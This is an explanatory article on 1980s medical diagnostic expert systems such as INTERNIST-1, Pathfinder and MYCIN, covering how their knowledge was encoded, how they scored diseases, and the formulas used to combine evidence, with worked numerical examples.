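# Medical diagnostic expert systems of the 1980s: how INTERNIST-1, Pathfinder and similar programs were built, tested and used, and what they show about reliable AI diagnosis

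## What a diagnostic program has to do, and the systems built to do it

Medical diagnostic expert systems are computer programs that take a doctor's observations of a patient and return a list of diseases that could explain them. Researchers in the United States and Britain wrote the forerunners in the 1960s. The best-known programs came in the 1970s and 1980s: MYCIN for severe bacterial infections, INTERNIST-1 for all of general internal medicine, and Pathfinder for diseases of the lymph nodes.

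The 2014 survey *Computer-Based Diagnostic Expert Systems in Rheumatology* defines an expert system as an artificial intelligence program "designed to provide expert-level solutions to complex problems". Most builders kept the knowledge base, which stores the facts linking diseases to findings, separate from the program that reasons with those facts. They disagreed for some thirty years about how to use the facts to rank the possible diseases.

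### The task

A finding is anything a doctor can observe about a patient, such as a symptom, a physical sign, a test result or a feature seen under the microscope. A differential diagnosis is the list of diseases that could explain a patient's findings. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) describes diagnosis as a loop. The doctor notes some findings, draws up a differential diagnosis, decides what else to look at or which costly test to order, and repeats these steps until there is nothing useful left to observe. Psychologists had found that physicians often work this way.

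Pathfinder follows the same loop. Heckerman and colleagues, who built it, describe a consultation with a pathologist, a doctor who diagnoses disease from tissue samples. The screen first lists every disease with its probability, given only that the patient has had a lymph node removed. The pathologist reports that follicles, round clusters of immune cells, fill more than 90 percent of the section, and the program revises the list. It does so again after two more observations, about how the follicles and the cells within them are arranged. The pathologist then asks what to look for next, and the program suggests monocytoid cells, which help to distinguish the two leading candidates, early AIDS and a benign overgrowth of follicles. The pathologist finds these cells in prominent numbers, which leaves early AIDS as the only remaining diagnosis.

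Advising on the next observation takes far more computation than the ranking. A complete answer would require comparing every plan of the type "look for A; if it is there, look for B; otherwise stop", and with *n* findings still open there are more than 2ⁿ such plans. In 1968 Anthony Gorry and Octo Barnett introduced a shortcut that Pathfinder later adopted. The program assumes that the doctor will make just one more observation before deciding, picks the most valuable one, and repeats the calculation once the result is known. The shortcut can miss a pair of tests that reveal little unless done together. Gorry and Barnett found that it did not significantly reduce the accuracy of their own program, which diagnosed congenital heart disease. Pathfinder's builders had run no such experiment by 1992 and relied on their expert's good impression of the program's questions.

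A pathologist can misread a slide or combine the findings into the wrong diagnosis. A program of this type helps only with the second error. If the pathologist misreads the slide, the program's calculation starts from a false finding.

### Bayes' theorem, with two diseases and one finding

In *Uncertainty and Decisions in Medical Informatics*, Szolovits calls uncertainty "the central, critical fact about medical reasoning" because patients describe their illness imprecisely, laboratories make errors, and physiologists only partly understand the body. Probability is the standard mathematics for uncertainty, and the first diagnostic programs used it.

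In *A Mathematical Approach to Medical Diagnosis* (1961), Warner, Toronto and colleagues published a table relating 33 conditions seen at a heart laboratory in Utah, one of them "normal", to 50 findings. They took the figures from published studies and the records of 1,035 patients, and estimated them for rare defects. Two of the conditions are forms of atrial septal defect, a hole in the wall between the heart's upper chambers. In the common form, pressure in the lung arteries is not seriously raised, but in the rare form it is at least as high as in the aorta.

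Of the patients doctors referred to the laboratory, 8.1 percent had the common form and 0.1 percent the rare form. These are the prior probabilities, the chances of each form before anyone has looked for mild cyanosis, a bluish tint of the skin. Mild cyanosis occurs in 2 percent of patients with the common form and 30 percent of those with the rare form.

Among 10,000 referred patients, about 810 would have the common form, and 16 of those would be mildly blue. Ten would have the rare form, and 3 of those would be mildly blue. If a mildly blue patient must have one form or the other, the chance of the rare one is 3 in 19, or about 16 percent, up from just over 1 percent before the finding.

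The same calculation is quicker in odds. The finding is 15 times as frequent in the rare form as in the common one (30 divided by 2), and this number is called the likelihood ratio. Under Bayes' theorem, the odds after the finding equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. The prior odds of the rare form are 1 to 81, so the odds after the finding are 15 to 81. The common form is still more probable, even though the finding points strongly to the rare one. Heckerman and colleagues note that physicians often forget the prior probability when they make a diagnosis. A program that stores it will not leave it out.

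The theorem also lets a program store the probability of a finding given a disease and use it to calculate what doctors want, the probability of the disease given the finding. The second probability changes with the mix of patients, but Warner and colleagues expected the first to stay the same from one laboratory to the next. Only the prior probabilities and the patients' ages would then need local figures.

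### Several findings at once

Patients have more than one finding. Suppose the mildly blue patient is also short of breath, which the Utah table gives as 80 percent for the rare form and 35 percent for the common one. The likelihood ratio is about 2.3, which raises the odds of the rare form to roughly 34 to 81, or a probability of 30 percent. If the patient also tires easily, with frequencies of 90 percent for the rare form and 50 percent for the common one, the ratio is 1.8 and the probability rises to 43 percent.

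Multiplying in this way is correct only under conditional independence, the assumption that once the disease is known, the presence of one finding doesn't change the probability of another. Breathlessness and fatigue may not satisfy it. If breathless patients with either defect nearly always tire easily too, the program has counted the same evidence twice. Fatigue then adds little to what breathlessness already showed, and the right answer stays close to 30 percent.

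Warner and colleagues knew of the danger and chose their findings to limit it. Clubbing, a swelling of the fingertips, occurs in the same patients as severe cyanosis, so they included it in the definition of severe cyanosis instead of listing it separately. They warned that redundant findings would raise the probability of some diseases without good reason when present and lower it too far when absent.

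They accepted the assumption because the alternative was unmanageable. Fifty yes-or-no findings can occur in more than a quadrillion combinations, and without any assumption a program needs a probability for each combination in each disease. With conditional independence it needs fifty numbers per disease. The early programs made a second assumption as well, that each patient has exactly one of the diseases on the list. Heckerman and colleagues give the name simple Bayes to any model that rests on both:

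P(disease | findings) = P(disease) × P(finding 1 | disease) × P(finding 2 | disease) × …, divided by the sum of the same product over all the diseases

where the upright bar reads "given".

The harm these assumptions do depends on the field. In lymph-node pathology, it is reasonable to assume a single disease, since two diseases almost never occupy the same part of the same node. It is not reasonable to assume that findings are independent, because in certain diseases abundant follicles make it much more likely that the channels between them have been destroyed. In general internal medicine, the single-disease assumption fails constantly. In *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, Myers recalled one case in which INTERNIST-1 reached eleven correct diagnoses.

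### The probability programs and their critics

Ledley and Lusted (1959), in *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis*, proposed the simple Bayes model for medicine. A later commentary, *Reasoning Foundations of Medical Diagnosis Revisited*, ranks their article as the most important on the subject before 1960. It also notes that computers of the time ran jobs only in batches, which ruled out a step-by-step exchange with the doctor.

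Warner's group applied the proposal to congenital heart disease in 1961, with the table on punched cards and a checklist for the physician to fill in. In 1968, Gorry and Barnett added a way to choose the next observation. In Leeds, the surgeon F. T. de Dombal and his colleagues applied simple Bayes to acute abdominal pain and in 1972 published a trial on patients as they arrived at the hospital. Most of these early programs did well when their builders evaluated them, and several gave more accurate diagnoses than experienced physicians.

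Even so, many researchers gave up on probability in the early 1970s. Their first objection was that the programs covered too few diseases. De Dombal's program chose among seven causes of pain, and critics doubted that its success would carry over to a realistic range of diseases. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) wrote in *INTERNIST-I, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant* that nobody had yet successfully adapted a limited-domain program for more general use.

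The independence assumption drew the sharpest criticism, and the critics had data to support them. Heckerman and colleagues report that one group showed a simple Bayes program became significantly less accurate as its builders added findings, and traced the loss to findings that were not independent. Another group showed that the assumption could be unrealistic even in a small domain. Yet dropping it seemed hopeless. In *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*, Szolovits and Pauker recall that in 1978 they thought a full account of the dependencies would take vast numbers of joint probabilities for even a small problem, while assuming independence everywhere "was clearly wrong". Gorry, who had built two of the probability programs, came to reject the approach.

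These arguments showed that simple Bayes had faults, but not that another method would do better with the same knowledge. Nobody ran that comparison on Pathfinder's diseases until years later. When Pathfinder's builders began in 1983, they were convinced that simple Bayes would seriously impair their program.

### Imitating the expert

The alternative was to copy how experienced physicians reason. They diagnose hundreds of diseases without a table of joint probabilities, so a program that reasoned as they did might not need one either. There was some reason for optimism, since by the early 1970s, according to Szolovits and Pauker, the first expert systems had matched human experts at symbolic mathematics and at working out the structure of chemical compounds. Some researchers also argued that probability and decision theory were not expressive enough to represent what an expert knows. Heckerman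 and colleagues later argued against imitation because a program that mimics experts, though useful to a novice or a tired doctor, tends to repeat the experts' mistakes.

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe developed at Stanford in the 1970s, stored its knowledge of blood infections and meningitis as if-then rules. Each rule carried a certainty factor, a number from -1 to 1 showing how much the evidence changes belief in the conclusion. Most of the prominent medical expert systems of the period were not rule-based, although people often describe them all that way because MYCIN became so well known.

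Jack Myers, a renowned diagnostician at the University of Pittsburgh, began the INTERNIST-1 project around 1971 because internal medicine had outgrown any one person's memory, and because busy doctors often failed to think of the right diagnosis even when they knew the relevant facts. His partner, the computer scientist Harry Pople, knew no medicine. *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2010) describes how Pople had Myers think aloud over difficult cases, a technique that the psychologist Herbert Simon had developed to study chess masters. After dozens of cases, Myers felt that he had been through a kind of psychoanalysis, and people jokingly nicknamed the program "Jack in the box".

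INTERNIST-1 stored the knowledge that came out of this work as disease profiles rather than rules. Each profile listed a disease's possible findings with numerical weights, and the program ranked diseases by a score computed from those weights. Myers distinguished the method from Bayesian systems because the program settled on a diagnosis when that disease's score was far enough ahead of its nearest competitor's. Szolovits and Pauker nevertheless thought the scores looked "somewhat like log odds", the logarithm of the quantity in the heart example.

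The next programs drew on both traditions. In the mid-1980s Randolph Miller and Myers turned INTERNIST-1 into Quick Medical Reference (QMR), which put the same knowledge base on a personal computer and let doctors consult it one part at a time. In the same years, Barnett's laboratory at Massachusetts General Hospital produced DXplain, which also used numerical ratings to link findings to diseases. Warner's group followed in the late 1980s with Iliad, which relied largely on Bayes' theorem.

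Pathfinder, a joint project of Stanford and the University of Southern California, started with rules. The first prototype used plain logic with no measure of uncertainty. It worked through its rules in a fixed order, so the pathologist, Bharat Nathwani, had to answer many questions that had no bearing on the diseases still under consideration. He found this frustrating, and the team dropped the rules within the first year. They modeled the way the program conducted a case on QMR, but Heckerman and colleagues rejected QMR's scoring scheme because it had no theoretical foundation.

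## Recording a physician's knowledge and ranking diseases: how INTERNIST-1 worked

Disease profiles were the Pittsburgh group's second attempt. Pople's first program reasoned from anatomy and the mechanisms of disease, because Myers had brought up both while explaining his cases. It searched chains of cause and effect for a single explanation of all the findings. Miller recalls that its running time grew exponentially with the number of findings. The search never settled on an explanation if the patient had two unrelated diseases, or even one finding that the main disease did not explain. After about a year the group abandoned this program. At Myers's suggestion, they linked findings directly to diseases and left out most of the mechanisms in between.

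*DIALOG* (Pople, Myers and Miller, 1975) described the simpler program under its original name and reported that it could handle difficult cases with several diagnoses. The scoring could be done by hand, and most of the labor went into building the knowledge base.

### Writing the disease profiles

By 1982 the group had put 15 person-years into the knowledge base. Miller and colleagues counted over 500 disease profiles, about 3,550 findings and about 2,600 links between diseases. They estimated that the knowledge base covered 70 to 75 percent of the major diagnoses in internal medicine.

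Volunteers, mostly medical students and doctors in training, wrote many of the profiles. A volunteer picked a disease that had no profile, read the textbooks and then 50 to 250 journal articles, and listed the disease's findings. This took two to four weeks of full-time work. Myers had a photographic memory, but he required every finding to have been reported by two separate groups in patients they had seen themselves. The average profile contained 85 findings.

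Myers led a seminar on each draft profile, and the group compared the draft with the profiles of similar diseases. If the profile of widespread tuberculosis included urinary findings and that of widespread candida infection did not, somebody went back to the library to check. Myers then tried the new profile on a textbook case of the disease and later on harder published cases. When the program missed a well-documented diagnosis, he performed what Miller calls an "autopsy on the system". He changed a profile only when the literature supported the change, which kept the group from adjusting the knowledge base to get a particular case right.

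Since Myers supervised all the profiles, other doctors might have produced different ones from the same evidence. In the early 1990s Nunzia Giuse and her colleagues gave clinicians at seven sites the same 109 articles and a software tool that enforced the project's rules, and asked them to profile perinephric abscess, an infection around the kidney. Miller reports that the profiles were remarkably similar, to a statistically significant degree. The result supports the method of turning articles into a profile, but does not show that the sites would have chosen the same articles.

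The knowledge base also held links between diseases and about 6,500 entries relating findings to each other. A link recorded that one disease precedes another, predisposes to it, causes it, or occurs alongside it for unknown reasons. The entries on findings captured facts about how one finding bears on another. For example, a patient with scanty menstrual periods must be female. Some of these entries blocked pointless or risky requests, such as asking about the size of a spleen that had been removed.

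### Three ratings and their points

Each finding in a disease profile has two ratings. Its evoking strength, from 0 to 5, shows how strongly the finding suggests that disease. Its frequency, from 1 to 5, shows how often patients with the disease have the finding. Each finding also has an import, from 1 to 5, which is the same for every disease and shows how important it is to explain the finding. A massively enlarged spleen has an import of 5, and loss of appetite has an import of 1.

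The program converts the ratings into points. It uses the evoking strength when the patient has a finding in the disease's profile, the frequency when the patient lacks a finding in the profile, and the import when the patient has a finding that is not in the profile.

| Rating | Evoking strength (finding present) | Frequency (finding absent) | Import (finding not in the profile) |
|---|---|---|---|
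| 0 | Too common to suggest any disease: +1 | | |
| 1 | The disease is a rare cause: +4 | Rare in the disease: −1 | Common in healthy people: −2 |
| 2 | The disease causes a sizable minority of instances: +10 | A sizable minority of patients: −4 | Often safe to ignore: −6 |
| 3 | The disease is the leading cause, but not by far: +20 | About half of patients: −7 | Medium importance: −10 |
| 4 | The disease is by far the main cause: +40 | Most patients: −15 | Rarely safe to ignore: −20 |
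| 5 | The finding proves the disease: +80 | Practically all patients: −30 | Some final diagnosis must explain it: −40 |

The points roughly double at each step because the people who assigned the ratings meant two findings of evoking strength 4 to count as much as one of strength 5, and two of strength 3 as much as one of strength 4 (Pople, 1982, *Heuristic Methods for Imposing Structure on Ill-Structured Problems*).

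Some of the ratings were based on more evidence than others. Contributors based the frequencies on the number of patients in published reports who had the finding. The evoking strengths came mainly from Myers and other senior clinicians. Once about half the knowledge base existed, they could also compare a new evoking strength with those of other diseases for the same finding. Miller and colleagues described all three ratings as shorthand for judgment, because in most cases the medical literature contained no true quantitative information.

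Frequency corresponds to the probability of a finding given a disease, the quantity in the Utah heart table. Evoking strength resembles the reverse, the probability of a disease given a finding. Because evoking strength already reflects how common the disease is, INTERNIST-1 needed no separate prior probabilities. But it also depends on the mix of patients, so evoking strengths that suit a Pittsburgh teaching hospital may not suit a rural clinic.

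### Scoring one disease

The user begins a consultation by typing in the findings that are present and those known to be absent. The wording has to match the program's vocabulary exactly, as in ABDOMEN PAIN RIGHT UPPER QUADRANT. For each finding that is present, the program looks up every disease whose profile contains it, then combines these diseases into one master list.

For each disease on the master list, the program keeps four lists of findings:

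- findings that the patient has and the profile contains
- findings in the profile that the patient is known not to have
- findings that the patient has but the profile does not contain
- findings in the profile that the user has not yet mentioned, which supply the program's questions

The first list adds points, and the second and third subtract them. A disease also gets a bonus if it is linked to one the program has already diagnosed in the same patient. The bonus is 20 points times the link's frequency rating.

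The 1982 paper prints the full profile of alcoholic hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver in heavy drinkers. Suppose a patient has jaundice, fever and spider angiomata, which are small clusters of blood vessels in the skin. A blood test shows a level of the liver enzyme SGOT between 120 and 400. The patient has a normal appetite and one other finding, of import 3, that is not in the profile.

| Observation | Rating | Points |
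|---|---|---|
| Jaundice | evoking strength 1 | +4 |
| Spider angiomata | evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| SGOT 120 to 400 | evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| Fever | evoking strength 0 | +1 |
| No loss of appetite | frequency 4 | −15 |
| One finding outside the profile | import 3 | −10 |
| Total | | 0 |

The normal appetite subtracts more from the score for alcoholic hepatitis than jaundice and spider angiomata together add. But a total of zero does not rule the disease out, because the program only compares scores with each other. If every other disease on the list scored below zero, alcoholic hepatitis would rank first.

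After diagnosing alcoholic hepatitis, the program would favor that disease's complications. The disease's profile links it to hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance caused by liver failure, with a frequency of 2. Hepatic encephalopathy would therefore receive a bonus of 40 points, the same number it would get for a finding of which it is by far the main cause.

The profile also shows how the program counts the same evidence more than once. Jaundice is the yellow color that appears when the pigment bilirubin builds up in the body. Some of the excess passes into the urine and darkens it. For alcoholic hepatitis, jaundice adds 4 points, dark urine 4 and a positive urine test for bilirubin 10, so the disease gains 18 points for what is largely one fact. If the laboratory also reports raised conjugated bilirubin in the blood, that adds 10 more. The total of 28 is more than the 20 points a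 disease gets for a finding when it is the leading cause of that finding.

The Pittsburgh group had given up probability, but their program added points for each finding separately, which treated the findings as independent. Miller and colleagues acknowledged this fault and said it made the program favor the most common explanation for a set of findings too strongly. Simple Bayes has the same fault when it multiplies the likelihood ratios for breathlessness and fatigue.

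### Telling competing diseases from coexisting ones

After scoring, the program sorts the master list and sets aside any disease that scores too far below the top one. The remaining diseases may affect different organs. A patient can have both heart disease and a brain disease, so the program should not treat them as alternatives. It has to pick out the diseases that are competing explanations of the same findings.

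The group first hoped to do this with a classification of diseases by organ and type. It allowed each disease only one place, but many diseases belong in several. Infectious mononucleosis affects the liver and swells the lymph nodes. Alcoholic hepatitis blocks the flow of bile in one patient and destroys liver cells in another.

They replaced the classification with a rule based on the patient's findings. Two diseases compete if together they explain no more of the findings than one of them does alone. Otherwise the patient may have both. The program groups the top-ranked disease with all its competitors into one "problem area" and assumes that only one of them is likely to be present.

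The test is quick because the program already has a list of what each disease fails to explain. In a case that Pople published, chronic active hepatitis explained a patient's jaundice and spider angiomata but not his weak legs or his contact with small mammals. Leptospirosis, a bacterial infection that people catch from animals, explained the weakness and the animal contact but not the jaundice or the angiomata. Together the two diseases explain more than either does alone, so under the rule they can coexist.

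### Deciding on a diagnosis

The program accepts the leading disease at once if it has no competitors. Otherwise, it accepts the leader only when its score is at least 90 points above that of the nearest competitor. The group chose 90 because it is slightly more than the 80 points given for a finding that proves a disease.

Such a finding can still settle a diagnosis almost alone. If two diseases have equal scores and a test then turns up a finding that occurs only in the first, the first gains 80 points. The second cannot account for the finding, so it loses points according to the finding's import. With an import of 3 or more, the gap is at least 90 points.

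Comparing the top-ranked disease with the other candidates lets the program diagnose by exclusion. It can reach the right answer without a biopsy if the other candidates score far enough below it. Pople cites a test of this approach by Sherman, who, in a 1981 MIT thesis, gave two diagnostic methods the same knowledge of birth defects. One method followed INTERNIST-1 and accepted the leading syndrome only if it outscored the runner-up by a certain margin. The other, based on an earlier program for taking patients' histories, accepted any syndrome whose score passed a fixed threshold.

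On 35 cases, the margin method found the correct syndrome in 34 and reached no conclusion in one. The threshold method found the correct syndrome in 30, reached no conclusion in four and named a wrong syndrome in two, including one where it also named the correct one. The differences in errors were not statistically significant, but Sherman traced them to the two rules. In both cases with a wrong syndrome, another syndrome had nearly the same score, so the margin method would have delayed its conclusion.

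### Asking questions

When no disease has a sufficient lead, the program asks for more findings. It chooses among three modes according to how close the competition is:

- **Ruling out**, when the problem area has five or more diseases within 45 points of the top. The program asks about findings that are frequent in the contenders, since each "no" lowers a score.
- **Discriminating**, when two to four diseases are that close. The program looks for findings that will drive their scores apart.
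- **Pursuing**, when the runner-up is 46 to 89 points behind. The program asks about findings with a high evoking strength for the leader, in the hope of confirming it.

The program generally asks all its useful questions about the patient's history before asking about the physical examination, and it leaves expensive or dangerous tests until last. After every few questions it scores every disease again, so a different disease may rank first and have a different set of competitors.

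*Internist-I transcript* (Pople, 1982) annotates the whole leptospirosis consultation. The patient was a man with a history of alcoholism whom hospital doctors had already diagnosed correctly. The user entered 25 findings, including fever, jaundice, low blood pressure and signs of kidney trouble. Chronic active hepatitis scored highest, with four other liver diseases close behind, and the program began trying to rule some of them out.

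The user answered "no" to four questions about abdominal pain, which lowered the scores of all the liver diseases and left systemic leptospirosis ranked first. Only sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, had a score close to it. The program switched to its discriminating mode, and a "yes" to shaking chills separated the two. It then pursued leptospirosis, and a positive antibody test settled the diagnosis.

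The program next removed every finding that systemic leptospirosis explained and began again with the rest. Jaundice was still unexplained because the knowledge base had separate profiles for leptospirosis of the liver and of the kidney. Myers says that the group divided diseases this way because those affecting the whole body had very long profiles, which gave them an unfair advantage over local ones. Leptospirosis of the liver had not appeared among the liver diseases at the start, but it now received a bonus for its link to the systemic disease, and the program accepted it after more questions.

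The program could not settle on a diagnosis for the kidneys. It asked at least twenty more questions, but leptospirosis of the kidney, the first of six diseases on its list, never got far enough ahead of the other five. The user eventually stopped the session.

When INTERNIST-1 ran out of useful questions in the pursuing mode, it accepted the leading candidate without the full margin. In the other two modes it put off the decision, displayed the remaining candidates in order of score and moved on to another problem area. A consultation ended when none of the unexplained findings had an import above 2.

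### Faults in the design

The program often began by considering the wrong diseases. Pople thought that most clinicians reading the leptospirosis case would have noticed a feverish illness affecting several organs, connected it with the small mammals and considered leptospirosis from the beginning. INTERNIST-1 worked on one problem area at a time, and it could use the links between diseases only after it had accepted one of them. By Pople's account, a poor start rarely led to a false diagnosis, but it wasted the user's time. It also forced the designers to limit how readily the program requested tests, because it might request an expensive one while investigating the wrong disease.

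Many minor findings together could also mislead INTERNIST-1. Eight findings of evoking strength 2 add up to 80 points, the same as one finding that proves a disease. Pople saw the program set aside important, specific findings because many less significant ones suggested a different diagnosis.

More serious errors arose after the program accepted a diagnosis, because it attributed every finding in the disease's profile to that disease and ignored those findings from then on. The profiles, however, included conditions that bring on a disease as well as its effects. Low potassium in the blood, for example, can help trigger hepatic encephalopathy. In one of the 19 published cases on which the group evaluated the program, INTERNIST-1 accepted hepatic encephalopathy as the explanation for low potassium. According to Miller and colleagues, it should have recognized the low potassium as a contributing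 cause and searched for a separate reason for it. Attributing findings to the wrong disease was the program's most frequent failing in that evaluation.

The same thing can happen when a disease causes a finding only through an intermediate step. High pressure in the portal vein, which carries blood to the liver, can make a patient vomit blood, but only if the pressure has first produced swollen veins in the esophagus. The profile listed both the swollen veins and the vomiting, so the program could attribute the vomiting to high pressure in a patient with no swollen veins and never look for the real source of the bleeding.

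It could not correct such a mistake later. INTERNIST-1 had no means of withdrawing a diagnosis, even when new findings contradicted it.

The profiles also had no general way to represent time. In appendicitis, pain typically begins around the navel, moves to the lower right abdomen some hours later, and is followed by fever. A patient with Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, might have had fever and lower right pain for a long time before pain began around the navel. Miller points out that the program could distinguish these two patients only by whether their abdominal pain was "acute" or "chronic". The group could build time into an individual finding, such as a blood transfusion two to six months before hepatitis B, but the program still could not follow the course of an illness.

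INTERNIST-1 had similar trouble with anatomy. In another of the 19 cases, it could not tell whether the pancreas or the liver was pressing on the patient's stomach, and it diagnosed a liver tumor when the patient had pancreatitis. It also had trouble with severity, and misjudged how low one patient's potassium was and how badly inflammation of the blood vessels had affected an organ.

If a contributor left a finding out of a disease's profile, the program treated it as one that never occurs in that disease. When a patient had the finding, it counted against the correct diagnosis, lowering its score by up to 40 points. Myers regarded the need for a complete and accurate knowledge base as the most important lesson of the 1970s. Repeated use of the program revealed many of the omissions, and the group could fix them one at a time. Fixing the faults involving time, anatomy and causes required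 a different kind of knowledge base.

### CADUCEUS, the planned successor

Pople set out to design a new program, CADUCEUS, that would restore the mechanisms of disease the group had removed from its first program. It would store intermediate states of the body that connect diseases to findings, such as high pressure in the portal vein. A disease could explain a finding only if the program had confirmed the state that connects them. For example, the program would have to establish that the patient had swollen veins before it attributed vomited blood to portal pressure. Miller and colleagues also expected intermediate states to reduce double counting. Jaundice, dark urine and bilirubin in the urine would all point to one state, "abnormal bilirubin metabolism and transport", and a disease that causes this state would earn points for it only once.

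This brought back the problem that had made the first program fail. Pople called it a paradox because a diagnostic program needs detailed mechanisms to check its explanations, but the same detail can prevent it from detecting that one disease explains several findings. Even in his simplified diagram, nine routes connected pallor with cirrhosis (scarring of the liver).

He solved this by adding shortcuts, which he called planning links. These connected pallor and jaundice directly to the broad category of liver and bile-duct disease. When two links led to the same category, the program would propose a common cause before examining the detailed routes. Diseases could belong to as many categories as necessary, which removed the restriction that had made the old classification useless for this purpose.

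CADUCEUS would also be able to revise any grouping of findings under one cause. Pople planned for it to keep several competing accounts of a case and favor those that needed the fewest separate causes. If an examination of the esophagus showed no swollen veins, the program would discard every account that relied on them and return to one in which the bleeding had another source. Twenty partly diagnosed problems can combine in more than a trillion ways, so the program would have to explore the most promising accounts first. Pople also wanted doctors to be able to enter their own interpretation of a case and have the program criticize it.

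The group hoped to put CADUCEUS into general medical use. A federal grant abstract on Grantome describes plans to study how doctors worked with the program and then measure its accuracy. But the new design needed far more knowledge than the old one, and much of it was not in the journals. Miller recalls that authors had no common way of describing how an illness develops or how severe it becomes, and few published series of patients described either. Myers remarked that he had given a person-decade to INTERNIST-1 and did not have a person-century left for Pople's version. He and Miller turned to QMR instead.

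## Choosing a formula for combining evidence

Once a program has numbers linking findings to diseases, it needs a formula for combining those numbers when a patient has several findings. INTERNIST-1 added points. Simple Bayes multiplies probabilities, but many researchers of the 1970s thought its assumptions were too unrealistic for medicine. Builders who wanted to avoid those assumptions had two well-known alternatives, MYCIN's certainty factors and the belief theory of Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer. In the mid-1980s several researchers, some of them on the Pathfinder team, worked out how these methods relate to Bayes' theorem and found that the methods needed independence assumptions of their own.

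### MYCIN's certainty factors

Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan first tried probability when they designed the numbers MYCIN used to weigh evidence. They gave it up partly because nobody had measured how often most findings occur in each infection.

The other reason was their expert's intuition. He gave a strength of 0.7 to his belief that round bacteria that hold a certain stain and grow in chains are streptococci. If 0.7 is a probability, the bacteria must have a 0.3 probability of being something else. The expert was uneasy with this conclusion because he saw the observations as evidence for streptococcus and not at all as evidence against it.

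Shortliffe and Buchanan therefore made the certainty factor a measure of change in belief, from −1 (the evidence disproves the conclusion) to 1 (it proves the conclusion). Heckerman (1992), in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, sets out the formulas. If two rules bear on the same conclusion with factors x and y, the program combines them into one factor:

- x + y − xy, if both are positive
- x + y + xy, if both are negative
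- (x + y) / (1 − the smaller of |x| and |y|), if one is positive and the other negative

Factors of 0.5 and 0.9 combine to 0.95. The order of the rules makes no difference.

Rules can also form chains, with the conclusion of one serving as a condition of another. In Heckerman's example, a rule concludes "heart attack" with a factor of 0.9 if the patient has chest pain and shortness of breath. The patient grimaces, which suggests chest pain with a factor of 0.7, and clutches his throat, which suggests shortness of breath with a factor of 0.9. For conditions joined by "and", the program takes the smaller factor, here 0.7. It then multiplies this by the rule's own factor of 0.9 to get 0.63 for a heart attack.

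Shortliffe and Buchanan also defined the certainty factor in terms of probability. If evidence raises the probability of a conclusion from p to q, its factor is (q − p)/(1 − p), the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. If evidence lowers the probability, its factor is (q − p)/p.

This definition does not fit the combining formula, as Heckerman showed in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985). Suppose a disease has a probability of 0.4 and two test results have factors of 0.7 and −0.5. Under the definition, the first result raises the probability to 0.82 and the second lowers it to 0.41. If the results arrive in the opposite order, the probability falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76, so the diagnosis would depend on which result arrived first.

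### Certainty factors as likelihood ratios

Heckerman kept the combining formula, dropped the definition, and looked for a probabilistic quantity that would obey the formula. The likelihood ratio does. In the heart example it compared two diseases, but here it compares patients who have a disease with all those who don't. The odds-likelihood method updates the odds of each disease separately with these ratios:

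odds(disease | findings) = odds(disease) × L₁ × L₂ × …, where L = P(finding | disease) / P(finding | no disease)

Heckerman set the certainty factor equal to 1 − 1/L when the likelihood ratio L is at least 1, and to L − 1 when it is smaller. With this definition, MYCIN's formula for combining two rules multiplies their likelihood ratios. For example, factors of 0.5 and 0.9 correspond to ratios of 2 and 10. Their product is 20, which converts back to a factor of 1 − 1/20, or 0.95. The two test results now combine to a factor of 0.4 in either order, which raises the probability of the disease from 0.4 to 0.53.

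Other conversions are possible, but Heckerman proved that any measure with the properties Shortliffe and Buchanan wanted must be a rescaled likelihood ratio. Two of these properties were that the order of the evidence should not matter and that a rule should have the same effect whatever else the program knows.

MYCIN's formula for chains of rules fits probability theory less well. A MYCIN rule has no effect when its condition is false. But if chest pain makes a heart attack more likely, the absence of chest pain must make one less likely, and the chain formula leaves this out.

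The likelihood ratio also resolves the streptococcus expert's objection. Suppose the observations raise the probability of streptococcus from 0.1 to 0.7. The probability of some other bacterium then falls from 0.9 to 0.3. The observations count against the other bacteria, as the expert insisted, and the 0.3 is what remains of the earlier belief. His objection applies to treating a probability as a measure of evidence, and is no reason to abandon probability.

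MYCIN's builders made the same mistake when they collected their numbers. Horvitz and Heckerman (1985), in *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty*, report that the experts supplied degrees of belief in a conclusion, but the program combined them as if they were changes in belief. Shortliffe and Buchanan had pointed out that the two are nearly equal when the conclusion is initially improbable. This approximation holds for the first piece of evidence, but not after several pieces have made the conclusion probable.

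Horvitz and Heckerman found the same fault in INTERNIST-1. Each evoking strength already reflects how common the disease is, so the program counts prevalence again every time it adds another one.

### Dempster-Shafer belief

Shafer objected that probability does not distinguish ignorance from balanced evidence. If a patient has one of three diseases and the doctor knows nothing else, a program using probability has to divide belief among them, usually a third each. It would show the same numbers if strong evidence favored all three equally. Shafer's theory, which extends earlier work by Dempster, allows belief to remain uncommitted to any one disease.

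The theory starts with a frame of discernment, a list of mutually exclusive diseases of which the patient must have one. For each finding, the expert distributes a total mass of 1 over sets of diseases. Mass on a set supports the patient having one of the diseases in it, without favoring any of them, and mass on the whole frame is uncommitted. The belief in a set is the total mass on that set and on any smaller set inside it. Its plausibility is the total mass on sets that overlap it. *Metaprobability and Dempster-Shafer in Evidential Reasoning* interprets belief and plausibility as the lower and upper limits of a probability.

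Dempster's rule combines two findings. The program multiplies each mass from the first finding by each mass from the second, and assigns the product to the diseases that the two sets share. If the sets share none, the program discards the product and scales up the rest so that they again total 1:

m(A) = the sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all sets B and C whose overlap is A, divided by (1 − the discarded total)

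Suppose one finding puts a mass of 0.6 on diseases 1 and 2 together and leaves 0.4 uncommitted. A second finding puts 0.5 on diseases 2 and 3 together and leaves 0.5 uncommitted. The combined masses are 0.3 on disease 2 alone, 0.3 on diseases 1 and 2, 0.2 on diseases 2 and 3, and 0.2 uncommitted. Disease 2 has a belief of 0.3 and a plausibility of 1, while disease 1 has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.5.

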